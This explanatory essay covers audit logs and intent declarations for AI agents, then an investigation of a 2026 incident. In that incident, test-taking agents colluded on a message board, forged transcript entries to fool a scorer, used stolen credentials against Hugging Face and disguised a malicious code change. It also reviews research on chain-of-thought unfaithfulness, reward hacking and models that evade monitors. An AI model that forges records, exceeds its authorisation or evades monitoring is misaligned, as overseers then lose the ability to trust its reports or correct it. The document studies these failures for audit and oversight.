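A hash chain protects the integrity of its entries, but it doesn't reveal that an entry is missing if nobody wrote it. Whoever holds the signing key can also delete an entry and rebuild the chain from that point. An outsider who has kept a checkpoint, which is a later hash from the original chain, can detect the rebuilding but not the absence of an entry that was never recorded.

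| What happened to the fourth email's entry | Hash chain alone | Chain with an outside checkpoint | Comparison with the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never wrote it | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Shows a missing entry |
| Someone deleted it from the middle and left the chain broken | Shows tampering | Shows tampering | Shows a missing entry |
| Someone deleted it and rebuilt the chain after the checkpoint | Finds nothing | Shows tampering | Shows a missing entry |

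The gateway's log is useful evidence because the gateway records the email as it passes through and doesn't rely on the agent to report it. The auditor should check each log against the other, because the agent may have invented entries as well as left some out.

In a 2026 experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's controlling software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, because a chain built over false entries is still valid. A log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The experiment doesn't show how often such faults occur in practice.

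The gateway can't resolve every case either. In the example, the agent's account was shared, so a person may have sent the fourth email. Zhao therefore classes this email as undecidable too, and suggests that the gateway record which program sends each message. An agent might also bypass the gateway, for instance by uploading a document to a website. The firm would need to block such routes or put a witness on each.

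Zhao also suggests that the gateway should check for a grant before it delivers anything, as a merchant checks a mandate. The gateway would then have stopped tx-23, and the firm would not have had to find out about it from an audit. But someone has to approve a great many emails, and people who approve each one separately may stop reading them. P-7 lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once, which reduces the number of clicks and still leaves a grant precise enough for an auditor to test.

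### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

EU law will require some companies to keep logs of this kind. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. Zhao, citing the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, reports that the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it is used for, so the firm's email agent might not be covered.

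Article 12's requirement concerns events, and a person's intention isn't an event that software can observe. A system can log that "alvarez" clicked a button at a certain time, but not what Alvarez meant to allow. As Zhao points out, Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim or who should write them. A company might therefore meet the requirement with a log that the agent writes about itself, but an auditor could not use that log alone to support the claim that a person approved every email.

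Article 14 deals more directly with the approver's state of mind. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A firm would do better to show how it trained its approvers and how often they refused requests, because a log of confirmations isn't evidence of that understanding or awareness.

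Standards bodies may issue more detailed rules on logging. An international standard on logging for AI systems had reached its final draft by August 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval in late September.

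## Requiring an AI agent to declare its intent before each action

A grant can show that Alvarez approved an email, but not why the agent chose to send it. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes that before each action the agent declare what it is about to do, what goal the action serves, why it chose the action and how confident it is. Separate software would sign and log the declaration before allowing the action, then compare the action with the declaration.

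The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Sato, who works at the Japanese company MyAuberge, submitted it in his own name, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Version 04 dates from 10 June 2026 and version 05 from 30 June. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a companion draft from August, still refers to version 05.

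Nobody seems to have published a test of the declarations. Sato's slides for an IETF meeting, *Mandate JWT & Cross-Principal Transaction ID (XPID)*, state that a reference implementation of his wider family of protocols exists, but give no link to it and describe no trial. Participants in an IETF hackathon checked part of the companion draft and found three ambiguities, which concerned how software groups log entries for signing, not the declarations.

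### From declaration to result

Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent to handle cancellations and owes a guest a refund of $480. Under Sato's scheme, the agent can't pay her directly. It has to send a request to a gatekeeper program, which Sato calls the Governing Enforcement Component, and include a declaration like this one:

| Part of the declaration | Example |
|---|---|
| Requested action | ProcessPayment |
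| Goal (up to 500 characters) | Refund the deposit on a cancelled booking |
| Type of reason (one of six) | Rule-based |
| Reason (up to 1,000 characters) | The guest cancelled before the deadline, so the hotel owes a full refund |
| Confidence (0 to 1) | 0.95 |
| Need for a person's judgment | None |

Identification numbers link the declaration to the agent's session, its permission and the booking.

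The gatekeeper rejects any request that has no declaration. If the declaration is in the right form, the gatekeeper signs and logs it, and only then checks whether the hotel's policy allows the action. The policy can depend on the declaration. In Sato's sample rules, an agent may process a payment only if it declares "instruction" as its type of reason, and may close a booking only if it declares a confidence of at least 0.8. If the policy allows the action, the gatekeeper carries it out, logs the result and compares it with the declaration. Otherwise, the gatekeeper logs the refusal and tells the agent which other actions it may take.

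A refused declaration stays in the log, so the agent can't file many declarations and later show only the one that fits, as the adviser did with his envelopes. The log also records the declaration before anyone knows how the payment turned out. But the agent sends the declaration together with the request, so it has already chosen the action and could still pick a reason to suit it.

### Nine entries for one payment

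Version 04 includes an example of an agent that tries to make a payment above its limit. The gatekeeper refuses, the agent asks for a person's decision, and the payment goes through once the person approves. The log has nine entries:

| Entry | Attempt | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Declaration: the agent inferred that it should pay, and sees no need for a person |
| 2 | First | Refusal under the policy, with no earlier refusals |
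| 3 | First | Result: denied |
| 4 | Second | Declaration: a retry, because the amount is above the agent's limit; the agent asks for a person's approval |
| 5 | Second | Result: waiting for a person |
| 6 | Third | Declaration: a person has approved, and the agent is acting on that instruction |
| 7 | Third | The payment changes from "pending" to "processed" |
| 8 | Third | Result: permitted |
| 9 | Third | Comparison: the action matches the declaration |

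Entry 6 gives the most useful of the three reasons because it cites the person's decision by number, so an auditor can look up that decision in its own record outside the nine entries. The auditor has nothing similar to look up for entry 1.

Sato's draft is inconsistent about whether the gatekeeper checks the policy on the second attempt. In the example, the gatekeeper refers the payment to a person without checking the policy, but elsewhere Sato requires it to check even when an agent asks for a person. An auditor would need to know which rule applies, because the absence of a second refusal could mean that the policy allowed the payment or that the gatekeeper didn't check it.

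An agent might also get a payment through on the first attempt by falsely claiming to follow an instruction. Sato requires the agent to identify the source of the instruction, but his list of checks for the gatekeeper doesn't include confirming that the source gave the instruction. The false claim would satisfy his sample rule for payments, which tests only the type of reason. The log would then be shorter and look better than the one in the example.

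### A matching name and a wrong payment

The comparison in entry 9 covers very little. The gatekeeper checks only whether the name of the declared action is the same, character by character, as the name of the action it carried out. Suppose the hotel's agent makes two mistakes with the refund:

| | What the hotel owes | What the agent pays | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | ProcessPayment | ProcessPayment | Match |
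| Amount | $480 | $4,800 | None |
| Recipient | The guest who cancelled | Another guest | None |

The gatekeeper would log a successful verification, as it would for the correct refund, so the match is no evidence that the agent paid the right person. But under version 04, a harmless difference such as "processPayment" would trigger a critical alert and stop the session until a person intervened.

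Even the names should rarely differ. Sato requires the name in the declaration to be identical to the one in the request, and the agent sends both together, so a dishonest agent would gain nothing by making them differ. Comparing the names could still reveal a fault in the gatekeeper, or an attacker who took over the agent after it submitted the declaration.

The agent could write the amount and recipient into its description of the goal, but Sato bans personal information there and in the details that the gatekeeper may log with the result. The ban protects guests' privacy in a log that nobody can edit, but it also prevents the agent from naming the guest. The agent could instead give the amount and the booking number, which an auditor could use to look up the guest, but the gatekeeper would still compare only the names of the actions.

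A stronger version would have separate fields for the amount, currency and payee, and compare each with the payment order. The agent could keep the payee private by using a cryptographic commitment to the account number. The payment mandates and email grants described earlier already tie permissions to such details. Sato's August companion draft requires every record of a policy decision to include a hash of the action. If the hashed data included the amount and payee, an auditor could check whether anyone had changed them after the decision.

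Version 05 still compares only names. Sato adds a "partial match" for when one name is more general than the other, such as "atp:booking:\*" and "atp:booking:confirm". His example could not occur in practice, because he also requires the gatekeeper to reject names containing an asterisk. A full mismatch now produces only a warning, though it is still critical in the companion draft.

### Confidence and missing reasons

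The agent reports its own confidence, and the gatekeeper can't verify the figure when it arrives. Over many payments, a confidence of 0.95 would be meaningful if about 95% of the payments made at that level turned out to be right. Version 05 introduces a check on overconfidence that uses refusals and referrals to a person, rather than whether payments turned out to be right. Over a window of at least ten declarations, the gatekeeper divides the number of refusals and referrals by the number of declarations with a confidence of 0.8 or more, and issues a warning if the result is above 40%.

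This counts disagreements with the policy, not wrong payments. An agent could declare 0.95 confidence for ten refunds and send all ten to the wrong guests without triggering a warning, as long as the policy allowed them. The formula also counts refusals of low-confidence declarations. Suppose an agent makes five high-confidence declarations and five low-confidence ones, and the policy refuses only three of the low-confidence ones. The result is 3/5, or 60%, so the gatekeeper warns of overconfidence even though the agent's low confidence was justified.

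Version 05 also makes it easier for an agent to adjust its confidence figure. When the gatekeeper refuses an action, it must tell the agent which parts of the declaration would have to change for the policy to allow the action. Sato's sample guidance refers to a required confidence of 0.75 or above. An agent that receives this guidance can resubmit with 0.75 whatever its first estimate was, just as a company that sees the test data in advance can build a model to pass the audit. Sato warns against revealing policy thresholds, but his sample seems to reveal one. An auditor would at least find both the original and the resubmitted figures in the log, along with the agent's explanation of what had changed.

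Some simple agents may not be able to give reasons, so a reduced form of declaration leaves out the goal, the reason and the confidence. In version 04, the gatekeeper logs the missing reason as "unspecified" and the missing confidence as 0.5, although the agent declared no such figure. It marks these entries as reduced and must refuse the action if the policy depends on a missing part. Sato recommends requiring the full form for risky actions. But a company that used the reduced form everywhere could log a declaration for every action without recording any reasons.

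### A gatekeeper that checks its own work

The gatekeeper logs the declaration, applies the policy, carries out the action, records what it did and then checks whether that record matches the declaration. In the companion draft, Sato calls the gatekeeper the "sole source of audit truth". If a fault made the gatekeeper pay the wrong account but log the right one, no comparison within its log could reveal the error. Comparing the log with the bank's statement could reveal it, as the mail gateway's log could in Zhao's example.

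Sato defines three levels of protection for the log. At the lowest level, the gatekeeper can be code inside the agent's own program, and the application may hold the signing key. Version 04 only recommends the comparison at this level, while version 05 requires it. At the middle level, the gatekeeper runs separately and holds a key that the agent can't reach. At the highest level, it runs on hardware that can prove which software is running. This makes it much harder for the hotel itself to tamper with the log, but unmodified software can still have faults.

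Sato claims that because the declaration comes first, fabricating intent afterwards is "structurally impossible within a conforming implementation". This is close to circular, because a gatekeeper that follows the rules never accepts a late declaration. An auditor therefore has to find out whether the gatekeeper that produced the log followed them. At the lowest level, someone who controls the application's key could write a new declaration after a bad payment, backdate it and sign it. Sato describes the protection at this level as "probabilistic" and recommends sending a signed record of each session to an outside log. That would expose later changes, but the gatekeeper creates the record only when the session ends, so someone could still rewrite the session's log before then.

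A declaration can also be false from the start. Under the heading "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof", Sato warns that a compromised agent may misrepresent its reasoning. He thinks the record is still valuable because an agent that acts against its declaration leaves a visible inconsistency. This is true if the declaration is specific enough for an action to contradict it and someone compares it with a reliable record of what the agent did.

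In version 05 he goes further and claims that reconstructed intent is open to rebuttal while committed intent is not. But Terren Peizer's trading plans had genuine dates, and prosecutors still used his messages and calls to challenge their purpose. A secure log can prove that the agent submitted a particular declaration, but not that the stated reason was the real one.

### Write-ahead logging in databases

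Databases have long recorded changes in advance for a different purpose, crash recovery. In write-ahead logging, a database writes each change to a log on disk before changing the stored data.

Suppose a bank moves $100 from Ann's account, which holds $500, to Ben's, which holds $200, and both accounts are in the same database. In a simple design, the log would contain three entries:

1. Ann's balance changes from 500 to 400.
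2. Ben's balance changes from 200 to 300.
3. The transfer is final.

If the power fails after the database changes Ann's balance but before it logs the third entry, the database finds on restart that the transfer wasn't final and sets her balance back to 500. If the power fails after the third entry but before the database changes Ben's balance, the database sets his balance to 300 on restart. If his balance is already 300, setting it again does no harm.

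This works because the log contains the old and new values, the database controls both accounts, and repeating a step gives the same result as doing it once. A declaration of intent also comes before the action, but it doesn't have to contain values that a program could restore. Once the hotel has sent a payment order to its bank, the gatekeeper also no longer controls the money.

### A crash before the bank's reply

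Suppose the gatekeeper logs the declaration for the $480 refund at 10:00:00 and loses power two seconds later. When it restarts, its log contains the declaration but no result. The log would look the same in each of these cases:

| What happened | If the gatekeeper pays again | If the gatekeeper tries to undo the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The order never left the hotel | The guest gets $480, as intended | The hotel asks her to return money she never received |
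| The bank is still processing the order | She may get $960 | The cancellation may arrive too late |
| The bank paid, but its reply never arrived | She gets $960 | The hotel may need her cooperation to get the money back |

Doing nothing is also risky, because she may never get her refund. The hotel can ask the bank, but if the order is still on its way, the bank may reply that it has no such payment, and the hotel would pay twice if it then sent the refund again.

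A safer method is to give the order a unique reference before sending it, and to use a payment service that treats any later order with the same reference as a repeat. The gatekeeper could then resend the order after a crash without risking a double payment.

Sato's design includes part of this safeguard. Each declaration has a unique number, and the gatekeeper rejects any number it has already logged, even after a restart. But an agent that tries again writes a new declaration with a new number, so the gatekeeper would let the second refund through. Version 04 doesn't require the gatekeeper to pass the number to the bank. The agent must also explain in a retry what failed before, but after this crash it can't tell whether anything failed. The gatekeeper's count of earlier refusals wouldn't help, because it doesn't include crashes.

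In version 05, Sato states that an action "cannot succeed without the corresponding commitment", because the gatekeeper gives the agent no result until it has logged both the declaration and the outcome. This can be true of data that the gatekeeper stores itself. But if the action is an order sent to a bank, the bank can carry it out even if the gatekeeper withholds the result from the agent.

### Failed, repeated, altered and undeclared actions

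A declared payment may fail, happen more than once or differ from the declaration, and an agent may also make a payment that it never declared. Suppose the hotel's agent includes the amount and booking number in every declaration, and an auditor compares one day's declarations with the bank's statement:

| Booking | Declared refund | Bank's statement | Gatekeeper's comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
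| 101 | $480 | $480 | Match | None |
| 102 | $390 | No payment | Match | Failed |
| 103 | $200 | $200, twice | Match | Repeated |
| 104 | $150 | $250 | Match | Altered |
| None | None | $90 | No entry | Undeclared |

The declared refunds and the actual payments each add up to $1,220, so an auditor who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong. The gatekeeper's log has four matches and no alerts.

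The bank accepted the refund order for booking 102 and rejected it a few hours later. By then the gatekeeper had logged a success, so only the bank's statement shows the failure. The gatekeeper's log is enough to detect some other failures. It contains a refusal if the policy forbids a payment, and it may contain a declaration with no result if the gatekeeper crashes.

For booking 103, the software that connects the gatekeeper to the bank received no reply and sent the order again. The bank's statement shows two payments of $200, but the hotel could have owed the guest two refunds of that amount. The auditor needs a reference on each payment to tell whether both came from the same declaration.

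To find the altered refund for booking 104, the auditor has to compare the declared amount with the bank's figure. If the agent had paid the right amount to the wrong person, the auditor would have to compare the payee's details from the bank with the guest's details from the booking. Bank fees and exchange rates can cause innocent differences in the amount, so the hotel should decide in advance how large a difference to accept. Otherwise, it could later choose a limit that excuses its own mistakes.

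The agent made the $90 payment through the bank's website, without using the gatekeeper. The companion draft requires the gatekeeper to raise an alert if its log contains an action with no declaration, but this payment never entered the log. An auditor would find it only by checking every payment on the bank's statement for a matching declaration. The hotel could also prevent such payments by giving the bank password to the gatekeeper and not to the agent.

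## When an AI agent's recorded reasoning is read as its motive

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, even when no one asks them to declare an intent. The model uses this text, called its chain of thought, to work through a problem, and its developer can store a copy. Because the model doesn't write it for a gatekeeper or an auditor, an investigator might hope it gives a more honest account of motive than a formal declaration.

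In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must attack software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying why. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

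### What the investigators had

| Evidence | Contents | Gaps and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | About 63,000 messages and 6,000 files | Agents also communicated elsewhere, and may have edited or deleted entries |
| Transcripts | Reasoning and actions from about 1,300 runs | Most lack some activity, none gives times for individual actions, and about 7% contain false entries |
| The main model | None | OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it |

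About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The investigators could read what the internal model wrote in July, but they couldn't put it in the same situation again to see what it would do.

The agents themselves made the false entries. They believed that the scorer, the program marking their work, would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found at least 96 transcripts with such entries. All were obvious small tests, though subtler forgeries might have escaped notice. The transcript is supposed to record what was executed, but here the agents could write in it. Their chain of thought was more reliable, because agents openly noted there that a forgery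 had worked.

OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts. Neither report settles whether they do, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

### A sample chosen by keyword

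OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To learn how much this sample left out, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in the sample. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen, and estimated from a larger test that the sample contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

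OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for runs that had used the main board. Some were already in the first set. When the investigators repeated their test, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of six more. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They found the false entries only at this stage. If they had relied on the first sample without reconciling it, they would have missed most of the attack and might have trusted every recorded action.

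Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far too many for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and report what it found. They then read selected extracts. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reporting on. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it temporary diagnostics. Sol's report didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

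Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that Sol had taken part in the incident. The investigators acknowledge they can't rule out that Sol misled them. A second analysis by another developer's model would have been a useful check, though it might have had similar blind spots. Outsiders can check even less, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the reasoning.

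### Answers or the scorer

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI similarly wrote in August that the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online. But METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

Part of the evidence is a count. Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits, and tagged every reason they gave:

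| Reason found in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration without a definite aim | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The counts of 97 and 89 do little to distinguish the two explanations. When limited to one main reason per agent, Sol tagged about 60 agents with the scorer and about 30 with solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these tags carefully. The categories also overlap, because an agent might look for a record of an earlier attempt either to copy its solution or to see how the scorer had marked it.

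The agents' circumstances are better evidence of their motive. Many had concluded that their task was impossible, in which case there was no solution to steal. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without completing it. An agent that needed only the correct flag would have had little reason to continue after that. But their instructions said that only the specified weakness counted, and they believed the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had used it. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most of the activity on the board was aimed at making flags look honestly won or hiding signs that they weren't.

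OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. An investigator who knew this but saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to understand why agents with the correct flag kept working for days. Their reasoning and messages explain it by showing that they wrongly believed the test made this check. This is probably the strongest argument for reading such records.

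The agents' conduct inside Hugging Face is less helpful. They downloaded private test data, as one would expect whether they wanted solutions or clues about the scorer, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Their interest in Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, after the attack had revealed little about the scorer. That fits METR's explanation, but many of the runs had also ended by that morning. OpenAI may simply have described the motive more loosely, since the agents could have used either kind of information to cheat on the test.

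The agents wrote openly about breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search for agents that had doctored their own reasoning to fool the scorer found none, and at least one agent seemed to assume that nobody would read its reasoning ("Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"). Both reports also found little reasoning about deceiving humans. This absence is weaker evidence, because an agent can act on a consideration without writing it down. The agent that labelled its malicious change as diagnostics chose a label that would reassure a human reviewer, whatever it had written beforehand.

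### Testing reasoning with a hint

A chain of thought that looks honest may not cause the action that follows it. As with the declarations in Sato's scheme, the action could already be determined, and the model could generate text to fit it.

Researchers test this by changing something they control, such as the prompt. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding "A professor thinks the answer is D," and the model answers D. The hint probably caused the switch, since nothing else changed, though the model's answers may also vary by chance between attempts. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor.

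*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues, reports early experiments of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the researchers rearranged the worked examples shown to the model so that the right answer was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. Such cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations supporting the answers the cues favored, and only one mentioned the cue. The others gave reasons related to the subject of the question, many of them plausible.

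For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer that the model was told came from unauthorised access. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and R1 in 39%, after correcting for switches that would have happened by chance. Both mentioned it less often on a harder set of questions. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that disclosed it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

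Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where a deliberate flaw let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

Given these rates, an admission is stronger evidence than silence. Suppose a model mentions a hint 25% of the time when the hint changed its answer, and 1% of the time when it didn't (the 1% is invented). A mention then has a likelihood ratio of 25 in favour of the hint's influence, while silence has a ratio of 0.75/0.99, or about 0.76. An observer who started at 50% should still put the probability that the hint mattered at about 43% after silence.

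### Four identical pairs of stockings

People also misreport the causes of their behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical. From left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the shoppers chose them, so position mattered. No shopper mentioned it, and when asked directly, nearly all denied it could have had any effect.

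Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by drawing on a general theory of what makes such a choice reasonable, not by observing what moved them. Shoppers in one of their studies, for example, cited the quality of the knit to explain which stockings they had chosen. A model trained on human writing has learned many such explanations and could well do something similar. But the shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, so those reasons can't have influenced the choice, whereas a model writes its reasoning first and reads it as it continues, so the reasoning could affect what it does.

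### Tasks that need written working

Whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer depends on the task. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then had the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need that reasoning. The answers depended heavily on the text for algebra problems and hardly at all for some simple science questions.

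A typical language model performs a fixed number of calculation steps for each token it writes. To carry out a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, as a person does with long division. Using a hint such as "the answer is D" takes no intermediate steps, so the model can use it without mentioning it in the recorded reasoning.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on this difference in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They repeated earlier hint tests with hints that took several steps of reasoning to use. The models then wrote out the steps, and a monitor could see what they were doing. Models could learn to hide such reasoning, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor. METR found something similar in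 *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a clue was too complex to use without writing, the models it tested nearly always revealed that they were using it.

On this argument, the Hugging Face transcripts should be better evidence than an answer to a quiz. In an attack that lasts days and involves hundreds of agents, a model has to keep track of plans, results and corrections, and it can't easily do that without writing some of them down. But it may not need to write anything to favour cheating in the first place. The transcripts are therefore likely to be more reliable evidence of what the agents knew and planned than of why they were inclined to join.

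Some of that inclination probably came from training. OpenAI found that during one of the main model's training runs, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and some earned rewards for it. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent took control of more of the computer than it was supposed to, changed the time and received its reward. An agent in July could have acted on a habit formed this way without any record of where the habit came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to examine how an agent's motives arose in training and deployment. That question was outside the scope agreed with OpenAI for this investigation.

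### GPT-6 Astra

The newest results suggest that chains of thought are becoming less informative. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, an analysis on LessWrong, quotes the system card (the developer's account of its tests) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. The card defines monitorability as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. One measure is the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches when it sees only the model's inputs and reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. The Stack reports that when the monitor had the full context, monitorability was also significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

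Gizmodo reports that in one of OpenAI's evaluations, simply telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. What the model writes can therefore depend on whether it has been told that it is monitored. The agents in July wrote freely about cheating, but an investigator shouldn't assume that a model told about monitoring will do the same.

OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign that Astra conceals messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning, which agrees with Emmons and colleagues' argument. OpenAI also reports in its system card that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This lower rate is reassuring, but it doesn't make Astra's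 reasoning a better record when a violation does occur. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend because nothing can yet replace this kind of monitoring.

A change in model design could weaken the argument from necessity. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a method called recurrent depth, in which a model repeats some of its internal calculations before it writes anything. As a result, part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist and several colleagues said the alarm was unwarranted and that the company had limited its use of the method. If later models do more of their reasoning this way, they could complete harder tasks without writing down the steps.

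### From reasoning to cause

An investigator who has only an agent's reasoning can most safely infer what information the agent had. The agent that wrote that the user had authorised only the target server had evidently registered that limit, whatever made it continue. This could matter a good deal to a court that asks what an operator's system had registered before it acted. The reasoning is also some evidence of a plan, but it gives only a possible motive, and the agent may have had others that it did not record.

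Conduct that matches the recorded reasoning strengthens the inference about motive if a rival explanation would predict different conduct. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent wrote that it would not send the email. Apparently it didn't. If it had asked for consent only for show, one would expect it to send the email anyway, so its restraint is evidence that the objection mattered. But it might have dropped the idea because it found something more promising to do.

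Promises to other agents need the same check. An agent called KAM1196A promised the board that it would run an experiment likely to ruin its own chances, then tried to delay it by two hours. After pressure from another agent, it wrote, "We'll honor," but the investigators could not confirm that it kept the promise.

To find out what caused the behaviour, an investigator would have to run agents many times and change one factor. Some of OpenAI's figures compare solved and unsolved tasks, but they don't come from an experiment of this kind. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. The obvious explanation is that the tasks were impossible, but longer reasoning could also explain the difference,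 because agents work longer on hard tasks and OpenAI found that agents which reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board.

After the incident, OpenAI ran an experiment and found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial products. This is good evidence that the setting affects this behavior. But OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the result can't show which made the difference. Nor does it show whether the agents were seeking answers or the scorer.

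An investigator could test METR's explanation in a simulated Hugging Face, using agents that already have the correct flag. The investigator would truthfully tell a random half that the scorer checks only the flag, and let the rest assume that it also reads their transcripts. Each half would need its own message board so that the informed agents couldn't tell the others. If worry about the scorer drove the attack, the informed agents should submit their flags and stop. If the agents mainly wanted credentials or wanted to help other agents, both halves should attack about equally often. Formal definitions of intent use the same reasoning, since they depend on whether an agent would still act if a given outcome were already settled.

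Suppose 60 of 100 uninformed agents joined the attack and 10 of 100 informed ones did. The belief about the scorer would then have raised the rate of joining by about 50 percentage points, whatever the agents had written. The investigator could also check how many of the 60 had mentioned the scorer in their reasoning, to judge how far to trust such statements from that model. Because agents on the same board influence one another, the investigator would need to repeat the experiment with many separate boards before relying on the numbers.

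Even then, the result would describe the model's general tendency, and nobody could say with certainty which of the 60 would have stayed out if they had known the truth. For the agents of July 2026, the investigators couldn't run such a test on the main model, and METR was told that OpenAI's researchers had no access to that model either.
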